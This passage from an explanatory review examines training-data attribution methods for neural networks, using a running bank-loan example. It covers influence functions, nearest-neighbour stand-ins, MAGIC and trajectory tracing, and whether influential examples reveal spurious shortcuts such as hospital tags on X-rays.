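Hanawa and colleagues defend the same-class test by arguing that users will distrust a model if told that it classified an image as a cat because of a similar image of a dog. The test is reasonable for explanations that present similar cases, but it is a poor test of influence, since pictures of dogs can help a network recognise a fish. The influence function had a low pass rate because a few training examples with very large gradients scored highest for test inputs of every class. Those examples may still have had large effects.

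The cosine of gradients passed the same-class test almost every time. For the bank's last layer, this is because dividing a loan's gradient by its length removes the size of its error but keeps the sign, as with RelatIF. The score is then the cosine of two embeddings, with a plus sign if the loan has the label being explained and a minus sign if not. The past borrower with embedding (0.4, 1.0, 0.2) has a cosine of 0.95 with the applicant, so this borrower scores 0.95 after a default and −0.95 after a repayment, whatever probability the model had given. If no two embeddings have a negative cosine, a loan with the other label can never come first.

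The same-subclass test is harder to pass using labels alone, because the merged labels do not identify the original class. But the distance between raw inputs, which does not depend on the model, passed it as often as the cosine of last-layer embeddings and almost as often as RelatIF. A high pass rate on this test may therefore mean only that a measure finds inputs that look alike.

### Nearest neighbours as a stand-in for the network

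Some methods explain a prediction by the training examples that most resemble the input, and use those examples as a second classifier. EBE-DNN, which Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) describe in *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, takes an input's embedding from a chosen layer of a trained network. It finds the k training examples whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to it and predicts their most common label. Each of these examples gets a weight of 1/k, and all others get zero. If seven of the ten loans nearest to the applicant's ended in default, EBE-DNN predicts default and presents those ten loans as the explanation.

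Dong and colleagues tested the stand-in with each of a ResNet's 20 convolutional layers. On CIFAR-10, it was about as accurate as the network when it used layer 16 or 19, but much less accurate when it used layer 15. On MNIST, all but one of the layers made it more accurate than the network. Based on the examples that different layers returned, they conclude that the method gives a transparent view of how the network decides.

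The accuracy figures cannot confirm this, because two classifiers can be equally accurate and still make different predictions. If the network and the stand-in are each wrong on 5% of inputs, they can disagree on up to 10%. Where the stand-in is more accurate than the network, as on MNIST, the two must disagree on some inputs. Dong and colleagues report no input-by-input comparison. If the network refuses an applicant whose nearest loans mostly ended in repayment, EBE-DNN would explain an approval instead of the refusal.

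Even if the stand-in always agreed with the network, the neighbours would still depend on the layer used to find them. For a test photograph of a blue car, early layers returned images with similar colours, middle layers returned cars with a similar front, and the deepest layers returned vehicles that sometimes looked quite different. If stand-ins built on two layers both reproduce the network's predictions but select different examples, that agreement cannot show which examples, if any, the network's predictions depend on.

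An experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained substitute networks on the same data as a target network, and also trained some of them to copy the target's outputs. Those substitutes learned to copy the outputs, but their TRAK scores were barely better at predicting how the target would respond to retraining. When a ResNet-18 substituted for a smaller ResNet-9, copying raised the linear datamodeling score only from 0.099 to 0.105. A substitute with the target's architecture reached 0.32 without copying.

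The bank could avoid the problem by using the nearest-neighbour classifier to make its decisions. The refusal would then actually be based on the ten loans, although the embeddings would still come from a network trained on all 10,000.

### Contribution and sensitivity

What an auditor can learn depends on what the bank provides. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, distinguish three situations. With the training program, an auditor can retrain the network and measure what a loan contributes through training. With checkpoints saved during training, the auditor can trace the loan's effect on that particular run. With only the final network and the data, the auditor can't observe the loan's contribution to training, so Wei and colleagues propose measuring the network's sensitivity to the loan instead.

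Their standard is further training. Start from the final parameters θ and continue training twice, once on all the data and once without example i. The sensitivity is

aᵢ = E[g(θ + Δ₋ᵢ) − g(θ + Δ)],

where g is the quantity being explained, such as the applicant's loss, Δ is the change in the parameters from further training on everything, and Δ₋ᵢ is the change without example i. The E stands for an average over random orderings of the data. Subtracting the run on all the data matters because an unfinished network would change even if nothing were left out.

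Suppose the engineers stopped training the unpenalized three-point model at θ = 0.05. One more step on all three points, with a step size of 0.05 on the summed loss, takes θ to 0.0775. The same step without point C takes it to 0.1875. For a test input with embedding 1, the sensitivity to C after one step is the difference, 0.11. If both runs continue to the minimum, the difference grows to 0.489, which is the full leave-one-out effect. The length of the further training is therefore part of the definition of sensitivity, and Wei and colleagues leave open how long it should be.

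In this model, further training reaches the same weights as retraining, because each loss has a single minimum. The two can differ for the boat loan. Suppose the bank uses no penalty, starts the weight for fishing boats at zero, and trains until the model fits the loan perfectly with a weight of 1. Further training without the loan leaves the weight at 1, since no other loan affects it, but retraining from the start without the loan would leave it at zero. The finished model is therefore not sensitive to the loan, even though the loan produced the whole weight.

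Wei and colleagues compared the scores from eight gradient-based methods with the effects of further training on four tabular datasets, CIFAR-10 photographs and SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews. They left out 50 or 100 training examples per dataset, one at a time, and averaged over 100 orderings. On the tabular data, first-order methods, which multiply gradients without using curvature, matched further training well at first but got worse as training continued. Influence functions stayed steady or improved, but never matched further training as closely as the first-order methods at their best.

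A gradient gives the direction of the next step, so it makes sense that it predicts short runs. Curvature improved predictions of longer runs less than the theory suggests. All the methods did much worse on photographs and text than on tabular data. On two tabular datasets where Wei and colleagues also retrained from scratch, the scores were almost uncorrelated with the true leave-one-out effects.

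Even measuring influence by further training can give many inputs the same explanation. On SST-2, two of the 50 training texts, the negative phrase "outnumber the hits by three-to-one" and "a fresh infusion", were the most influential for almost every test sentence. This result comes from actual training, so a repeated list is not always a defect of the scoring method. A larger pool of examples might have given more varied lists, however.

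### What influence functions approximate in deep networks

Koh and Liang derived the influence function to estimate the effect of retraining, and it does this well for penalised logistic regression. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested it on neural networks in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. They began with a network trained on measurements of iris flowers, which was small enough for them to compute the Hessian exactly. The rank correlation between the estimated and measured effects was 0.97 with weight decay, which acts as an ℓ2 penalty, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also made the estimates worse.

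Basu and colleagues measured the effects by continuing to train from the trained parameters, so their low correlations don't reflect any error that comes from retraining from scratch.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the gap between the estimates and true retraining into five parts:

1. Retraining from scratch can reach a different minimum from the one reached by continuing from the trained parameters.
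2. The damping constant added to the curvature acts as a penalty on moving far from those parameters.
3. If training stopped early, running it again for longer changes the network even with no example removed.
4. The formula assumes a straight-line response to the removal, while the true response curves.
5. Software only approximates the product with the inverse Hessian.

In their experiments on neural networks, the first three parts accounted for most of the gap. These parts are differences between two definitions of removal, so a more accurate calculation would not eliminate them.

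Bae and colleagues then defined a quantity, the proximal Bregman response function, for which those three differences disappear. It comes from the parameters that minimise the sum of three terms. The first measures how far the new outputs on the training set are from the current ones. The second is minus 1/n times the loss on the removed example, which makes the network fit that example less well. The third penalises distance from the current parameters. In the bank's case, the function describes how the network would change if it were trained to unlearn one loan while changing its other outputs as little as possible.

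They deleted 20 training examples, one at a time, from a tenth of MNIST and compared the estimated changes in test loss with three versions of the true change. The table gives the Pearson correlations.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continuing from trained parameters | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
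| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Twenty deletions are too few to estimate any single correlation precisely, and LeNet's figure in the last column falls to 0.52 when ranks are compared. But the last column differs from the others by too much to be chance. Retraining from scratch used the original starting parameters, so a new random start cannot explain the poor match in the first column.

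Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity from the one people usually have in mind, and that this quantity is still useful for tasks such as finding wrong labels. Their result supports using influence functions to describe the bank's finished network, but it does not help an applicant who asks whether the bank would have approved her if it had never made a certain loan.

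### Differentiating through the whole training run

An auditor who has the complete training program can estimate contribution directly. Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data, so that training on the same examples always produces the same network. It gives each training example a weight of 1 and treats the final output as a function of these weights. Setting a weight to zero means training that same network without the example. MAGIC computes the exact derivative of the output with respect to every weight by working backwards:

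1. Find how the output depends on the final parameters.
2. Go back one training step and load the parameters and examples used there.
3. Work out how each example's weight affected the output through that step.
4. Work out how the output depends on the parameters before the step, and repeat until the start of training.
5. Add up each example's effects over all the steps.

If the three-point model starts at θ = 0 and trains for two steps with a step size of 0.05 on the summed loss, θ reaches 0.05 and then 0.0775. In the first step, point C pulls θ down by 0.10, but the second step undoes almost half of that, leaving 0.055. In the second step, C pulls θ down by a further 0.11. The derivative therefore predicts that removing C would raise the output by 0.165. Training for two steps without C gives 0.2625, a rise of 0.185. An influence function computed at the final parameters would predict a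 rise of 0.257, because it assumes that training continued to the minimum.

Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% portions of the training data and compared the losses predicted by their method, MAGIC, with those of retrained networks. The average rank correlation was 0.96 for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For fine-tuning the language model Gemma-2B, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. The comparison puts methods such as TRAK at somewhat of a disadvantage, because they are meant to predict an average over training runs. Conversely, Zhang and colleagues note that the usual linear datamodeling score cannot judge an explanation of one specific network. Fixing every random choice, as MAGIC does, removes that problem.

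The accuracy falls as the removed portion grows towards 20%, because a derivative describes only small changes. The effect of removing a random portion is also easier to predict than the effect of removing the 20 loans at the top of an applicant's list, which may interact. For a single test input, MAGIC takes about three to five times as much computation as training the network once. That is less than TRAK needs for one input, but MAGIC has to repeat the calculation for each new applicant.

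Training must also be smooth, meaning that small changes in the examples' weights change the derivative only a little. Many standard training programs don't meet this condition. One remedy is to train for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but the scores then leave out whatever the network learned in those steps. An auditor could use MAGIC on the bank's existing network only if the bank had trained it smoothly and could reproduce the run exactly.

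### Errors in tracing a training run

Methods that need less computation also follow the training run but approximate it. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy these approximations lose in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* As their standard, they omit an example from one training step, leave all the other steps as they were, and measure the change in the final loss. This is narrower than the ordinary standard of removing the example from training entirely.

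Deng, Hu and colleagues sort the errors into three groups. The formula may not match the way the network was actually trained, the calculation may rely on a straight-line approximation, and the hardware may introduce rounding errors and other variations. The hardware errors were small. The most important mismatch was in the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. Earlier methods assume plain gradient descent, but most modern networks are trained with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales each parameter's step. Their version follows AdamW's actual updates. The table gives the rank correlation between the scores and the measured effects at the highest and lowest learning rates they tried.

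| Network and learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Image network on MNIST, 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Image network on MNIST, 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Using the right optimiser helped in every case, but at high learning rates the corrected scores could still be almost useless. A larger step takes the parameters further from the point where the straight-line approximation holds, and the errors build up over the remaining steps, so scores were much more reliable for examples used near the end of training than for those used early. A loan could rank lower on the bank's list partly because the network was trained on it early, when its effect is hardest to trace.

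Deng, Hu and colleagues did not analyse MAGIC. MAGIC avoids the optimiser mismatch by differentiating the real updates, and the remaining error is probably small because the method requires smooth training.

### The same computation with different removal effects

Even if the auditor knew the exact effect of removing each loan from the training data, those effects would describe how the network would have turned out with different data. When the network assesses the applicant, it computes an embedding from her application and multiplies it by weights that are already fixed, without looking up any past loans.

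Two banks with identical models can have different removal effects. Suppose both train the three-point model without a penalty, one on A, B and C and the other on three copies of each point. Both get a weight of 0.111, so their models compute the same output in the same way for every input. For an input with embedding 1, removing C raises the first bank's output by 0.489, while removing one copy of C raises the second bank's output by only 0.106. The computation that produced the output is the same at both banks, so the removal effect cannot describe it.

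The applicant could still learn from an exact removal effect that the bank would have approved her if it had never recorded a certain default, but not whether the network responded to her debts, her address or something else in her application. To find that out, the auditor has to examine the network itself, for instance by changing one entry in the application at a time and recording how the output changes.

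## Can training examples show which features a model relies on?

The loans on the applicant's list can suggest which entries in her application to change first. If the borrowers on the ten loans that most strongly supported her refusal all had high debts and a recent change of address, the auditor could start with those entries. But the list contains whole loans rather than individual features, so the auditor has to guess which shared feature mattered. The ten loans also share a label, and perhaps a region, an occupation and a lending branch.

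Suppose a network sorts X-rays of hands into children's and adults'. In the training set, every child's X-ray carries a hospital tag and no adult's does. For a new child's X-ray with the tag, the top training images will show children's hands, carry the tag and have the label "child". We would expect this list whether the network recognised the bones or only the tag. In the second case, the network relies on a spurious signal, or shortcut, which predicts the label but has no real connection to the task.

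Suppose an embedding has two entries, one for anatomy and one for the tag. In a network that relies mostly on the tag, a tagged child has the embedding (1, 3) and an untagged adult has (−1, 0). In a network that relies mostly on anatomy, the embeddings are (3, 1) and (−3, 0). The table gives the dot products of four test images with the training images of children and adults.

| Test image | Tag network: children | Tag network: adults | Anatomy network: children | Anatomy network: adults |
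|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child with tag | 10 | −1 | 10 | −9 |
| Child without tag | 1 | −1 | 9 | −9 |
| Adult without tag | −1 | 1 | −9 | 9 |
| Adult with tag | 8 | 1 | −8 | 9 |

For the first three images, both networks rank the same training images first. Their top-ranked images differ only for the picture of an adult's hand with a tag. The training set contains no such picture, so someone has to think of testing the tag and create the picture.

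### Shortcuts that researchers already suspected

Training examples can help when the researcher has a particular shortcut in mind. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, studied networks that decide whether one sentence follows from another. Earlier work suggested that such networks tend to answer yes when the two sentences share many words.

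The researchers fine-tuned BERT, a widely used language network, on 10,000 sentence pairs. It correctly labelled "The secretary encouraged the manager" as following from "The manager was encouraged by the secretary". But the training pairs that most supported this answer had little to do with active and passive verbs, and one just repeated the same sentence. The two sentences in these pairs shared many words, which suggests that the network may have relied on word overlap rather than grammar.

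To measure this, Han and colleagues plotted each training pair's influence against its word overlap and fitted a quadratic curve. A positive coefficient means that pairs with strong influence, for or against the prediction, have more overlap than pairs with little influence. The average coefficient was about 0.0033 for test pairs designed to have complete overlap and 0.0007 for ordinary pairs. When the researchers added a negation to the second sentence of some of the designed pairs, the coefficient for overlap fell from 0.0031 to 0.0005, and the coefficient for negation rose from −0.0011 to 0.0003.

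These shifts are consistent with the suspicion but do not prove it. Influence depends partly on similarity, so for a test pair with complete overlap, training pairs with high overlap may rank as influential even if the overlap did not determine the prediction. The coefficient was also nearly the same whether the network answered yes or no. Han and colleagues call the presence of a shortcut in the most influential examples necessary but not sufficient for concluding that the model used it.

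Even "necessary" may be too strong, because in the experiment by Tailor and colleagues, the influence function missed most of the altered images that had caused the network to rely on a small added pattern.

Readers can also narrow down which features a model relies on by highlighting the words in the input that most affect the prediction. Han and colleagues found that these words agreed with influential examples when BERT judged whether film reviews were positive. Training reviews tended to have more influence if they contained the word that most supported the prediction for the test review. The trend was the opposite for sentence pairs, perhaps because the answer depends on how words in the two sentences relate rather than on single words. Highlighting therefore helps less with sentence pairs, even though readers need more help with that harder task.

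### Planting a tag, a stripe and a blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal shortcuts that nobody suspects. They used hand X-rays in five age groups, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. To create a shortcut, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a background blur to the training images of one class.

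They then checked that the networks relied on these signals. They took images that had no signal and that the network did not place in the class the signal marked, added the signal, and measured the fraction that switched to that class. They call this fraction the spurious score. A network counted as spurious if its score was above 0.85 for one of the signals, and as normal if its scores were below 0.1 for every signal and class.

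The researchers ranked training images with influence functions, but computed them on a linear model that imitated each network. The linear models' outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the networks' outputs, so some errors may come from the imitation. The choice of influence functions over other methods probably mattered less, because on 150 test images their rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.88 with those from representer values and 0.76 with those from TracIn.

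Adebayo and colleagues compared two networks using the same-class measure of Hanawa and colleagues, which they computed as the fraction of top-ranked training images that belong to the test image's true class. They then used a statistical test to check whether the distribution of these fractions differed between the two networks.

When the test images contained the tag, stripe or blur, training images with the same signal appeared near the top of the ranking more often for spurious networks than for normal ones. An engineer who knew what to look for could therefore have found supporting evidence. There was no significant difference between the two kinds of network when the test images lacked the signal, which is usually the situation for an engineer who has never heard of the tag.

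The test also showed no significant difference between the two kinds of network on images that did contain the signal. By the paper's definition, such similarity means that a normal network could raise a false alarm. This result is hard to reconcile with the increase in tagged images near the top, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

Relying on a shortcut even improved the same-class measure, because the signal marked a single class and training images that shared it also shared a label. Adebayo and colleagues warn that the measure can give "illusory confidence" in a defective network. A hospital that used it to choose networks might pick one that relies on the tag over one that uses the bones.

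The measure also uses only the images' labels. Two lists could contain the same fraction of children's X-rays and still look different to a radiologist, so the lack of a significant difference does not show that a person would miss the shortcut.

The researchers advise testing for a suspected shortcut by explaining the prediction for an input that contains it, then checking whether the top training images contain it too. The table of dot products suggests a stricter version, in which the input contains the tag while everything else about it points to another class. But an auditor who has made such an image can give it to the network and see whether the prediction changes, which is how Adebayo and colleagues measured reliance. The training examples then add little to the test, though they may have given the auditor the idea for it.

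### Could people spot the shortcut?

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed network for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups and warned one about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

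| What participants saw | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, no warning | Spurious network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

With training images, the median rating was 3 in every condition. Among people who had not been warned, this was significantly lower than the rating from those who saw only predictions. The rating fell by the same amount for the normal network as for the spurious one, so the images seem to have made people more hesitant without helping them tell a good network from a bad one. Among people who had been warned, the images had no significant effect.

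Only people who had received the warning and saw concept scores clearly rejected the spurious network. These scores measure how strongly the network's predictions of a class depend on a feature, which the user defines by collecting images of it. The method tests one named feature at a time, so it can show reliance on the tag only if someone has already thought to test for it.

### Checking a prediction with similar examples

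Training examples may be more useful for an easier task, such as checking whether a single prediction is right. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay users to judge whether a network had labelled a photograph correctly. Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence. Some also saw a heat map of the important pixels, or the three most similar training photographs from the predicted class.

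On ImageNet photographs, people who saw similar examples judged 76.1% of the labels correctly. Accuracy was 72.4% for those who saw only the confidence and 72.6% for those who saw GradCAM, a common kind of heat map. On photographs of dog breeds, similar examples lowered accuracy from 61.7% to 57.2%.

Much of this harm came from adversarial images, which the researchers had altered slightly to fool the network. On unaltered dog photographs, people did best with similar examples. Weighted to match how often easy and hard images occur, their accuracy was 82.9%, compared with 81.1% for an automatic rule based on the network's confidence. For the altered images, the examples often showed a breed almost identical to the true one, and most people could not tell the two apart. Similarly, past loans that resemble an applicant's case would help a loan officer only if the officer could see how they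 differed from it.

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet task with 11 machine-learning researchers. Those who saw similar examples were right 76.7% of the time, compared with 68.0% for those who saw heat maps, but the groups had only six and five people.

Examples can also make a wrong prediction look more reasonable. In the experiments in *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example* (Kenny, Ford and colleagues, 2021), people judged a network's classifications of handwritten digits with or without similar training digits. According to the summary in *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022), those who saw examples rated the network's errors as "less incorrect" but rated its correct answers the same as everyone else. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) reports the same effect in two experiments with 349 people, though some of its data may be the same as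 the 2021 paper's. It also reports that people trusted the network less once its error rate rose above 4%.

Seeing similar training examples may help people understand a model's decision. Someone who sees that a badly written 4 resembles several 9s knows why the network got it wrong. But a loan applicant who is shown similar borrowers who defaulted could accept a mistaken refusal that she should have challenged.

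*Tree Space Prototypes* (2016) explains tree ensembles by picking a few representative training points for each class, using the similarity that the trees have learned. In a study added in a later version, people predicted an ensemble's output better with these prototypes than with Shapley values, which score input features. Predicting a model's output is a better test of understanding than judging whether its label is right, because people can often judge the label just by looking at the photograph. Even so, someone could correctly predict the tag network's output for every ordinary X-ray while wrongly believing that it relied on the bones.

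### Narrowing down the feature by contrast

When all the training examples in an explanation share a label, the model could be relying on any of many features. AIDE, a method by Nematov and colleagues, sorts influential examples by label and by whether they support or oppose the prediction, which gives the reader more to compare.

In one case, a network misclassified a photograph of a fish as a dog. The training photographs of dogs that supported this prediction all included people, as did the photographs of fish that opposed it. The photographs of fish that supported it did not include people. We would expect this pattern if the network used the presence of a person as evidence of a dog. Training on a fish with a person weakens that association and so opposes the prediction, whereas training on a fish without a person strengthens it.

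Nematov and colleagues then found other misclassified photographs of fish with people in them. That supports the idea, but they did not report how often the network classified such photographs correctly, or whether removing the person changed its prediction. The contrast also needs training examples that break the pattern. If every dog appeared with a person and no fish did, there would be no opposing training photographs of fish with people to compare.

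They also tested AIDE on text messages by planting three rules in the labels of a spam dataset. One rule labelled most short messages with a question mark as spam. They then explained predictions for messages that met a rule's condition and counted how many of the returned examples also met it. Among supporting examples, the fraction that did was 0.88–0.99 with AIDE, 0.52–0.93 with the influence function and 0.22–0.59 with RelatIF. RelatIF probably did badly because it gives less weight to examples with a high loss, which included many of the messages affected by the rules.

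The researchers confirmed that the network had learned the rules, but they did not run the same test on a network that had not learned them. That comparison matters because AIDE favours examples that resemble the input, so for a short question it might return other short questions whether or not the network used their length and punctuation.

In a study of AIDE, all 33 volunteers agreed that the contrasts improved their understanding, and 67–88% said that the explanation of a wrong prediction helped them understand it. The study did not compare AIDE with other methods or test whether the volunteers had understood correctly. The volunteers in the study by Adebayo and colleagues might also have said that the training images helped them.

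### Splitting scores and tracing parts of a network

If a method uses embeddings, we can also split each score by feature. The dot product of a tagged child's X-ray with a training image of a child is 10 in both example networks. The tag contributes 9 of the 10 in the tag network but only 1 in the anatomy network, and anatomy contributes the rest. Splitting the score therefore lets us tell the two networks apart without making a special image. Real embeddings are harder to read, because a single entry rarely stands for one feature a person could name. Bacha and George deal with this by linking a prediction to particular regions of particular training images.

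A similar split has worked for language models. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Coalson and others used influence functions to find the training documents behind a small model's toxic output. Removing the highest-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. The document scores had combined the effects of common function words, isolated odd words in harmless text, and toxic passages. Coalson's team then scored individual tokens (words or parts of words), filtered out the first two causes, and penalised the remaining tokens during training. Toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its previous level.

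Someone who read only the top documents might have settled on the wrong cause. Matlin and colleagues argue that a readable pattern in influential data is only a hypothesis until an experiment tests it. They add that a successful change to the data does not prove the explanation behind it, since the change may have worked for another reason.

Mechanistic data attribution starts from a part of the network whose function researchers already understand. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, studied induction heads, small components of language models that continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "A B" and later "A", an induction head makes "B" more likely. The method changes the influence function in two ways. It replaces the test loss with a measure f of how well the component does its job, and it uses only the component's own parameters. Apart from the sign, the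 score of training example i is

∇f(w)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ, w),

with the gradients and the Hessian restricted to those parameters.

The top examples were full of repetition, including LaTeX, XML and strings of meaningless characters. Chen and colleagues tested the scores by retraining four models with 14 to 160 million parameters. Leaving out high-scoring examples, at most 10% of the data, delayed the formation of induction heads, and repeating them sped it up. Doing the same with random examples had little effect. They also had a language model write programs that generated new text with the same kinds of repetition, and training on this text strengthened the heads by 10–16%. This result is better evidence about the feature than the list of top examples, because the new text shared the repetition but not the original content.

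The high-scoring examples mainly affected how fast the heads formed. Models trained without them eventually reached similar levels, and the heads still strengthened when the researchers ignored 95% of the examples during the critical period. Chen and colleagues also note that their scores leave out indirect effects, such as when an example changes an earlier component that the head depends on.

A hospital could in principle apply the same method to a part of its network that responds to the tag. The top training images would then be those that taught the network to detect tags. But in the example where every child's X-ray has a tag, these images would again be tagged X-rays of children. The hospital would learn that the tag mattered by studying that part of the network, not by looking at the training images.
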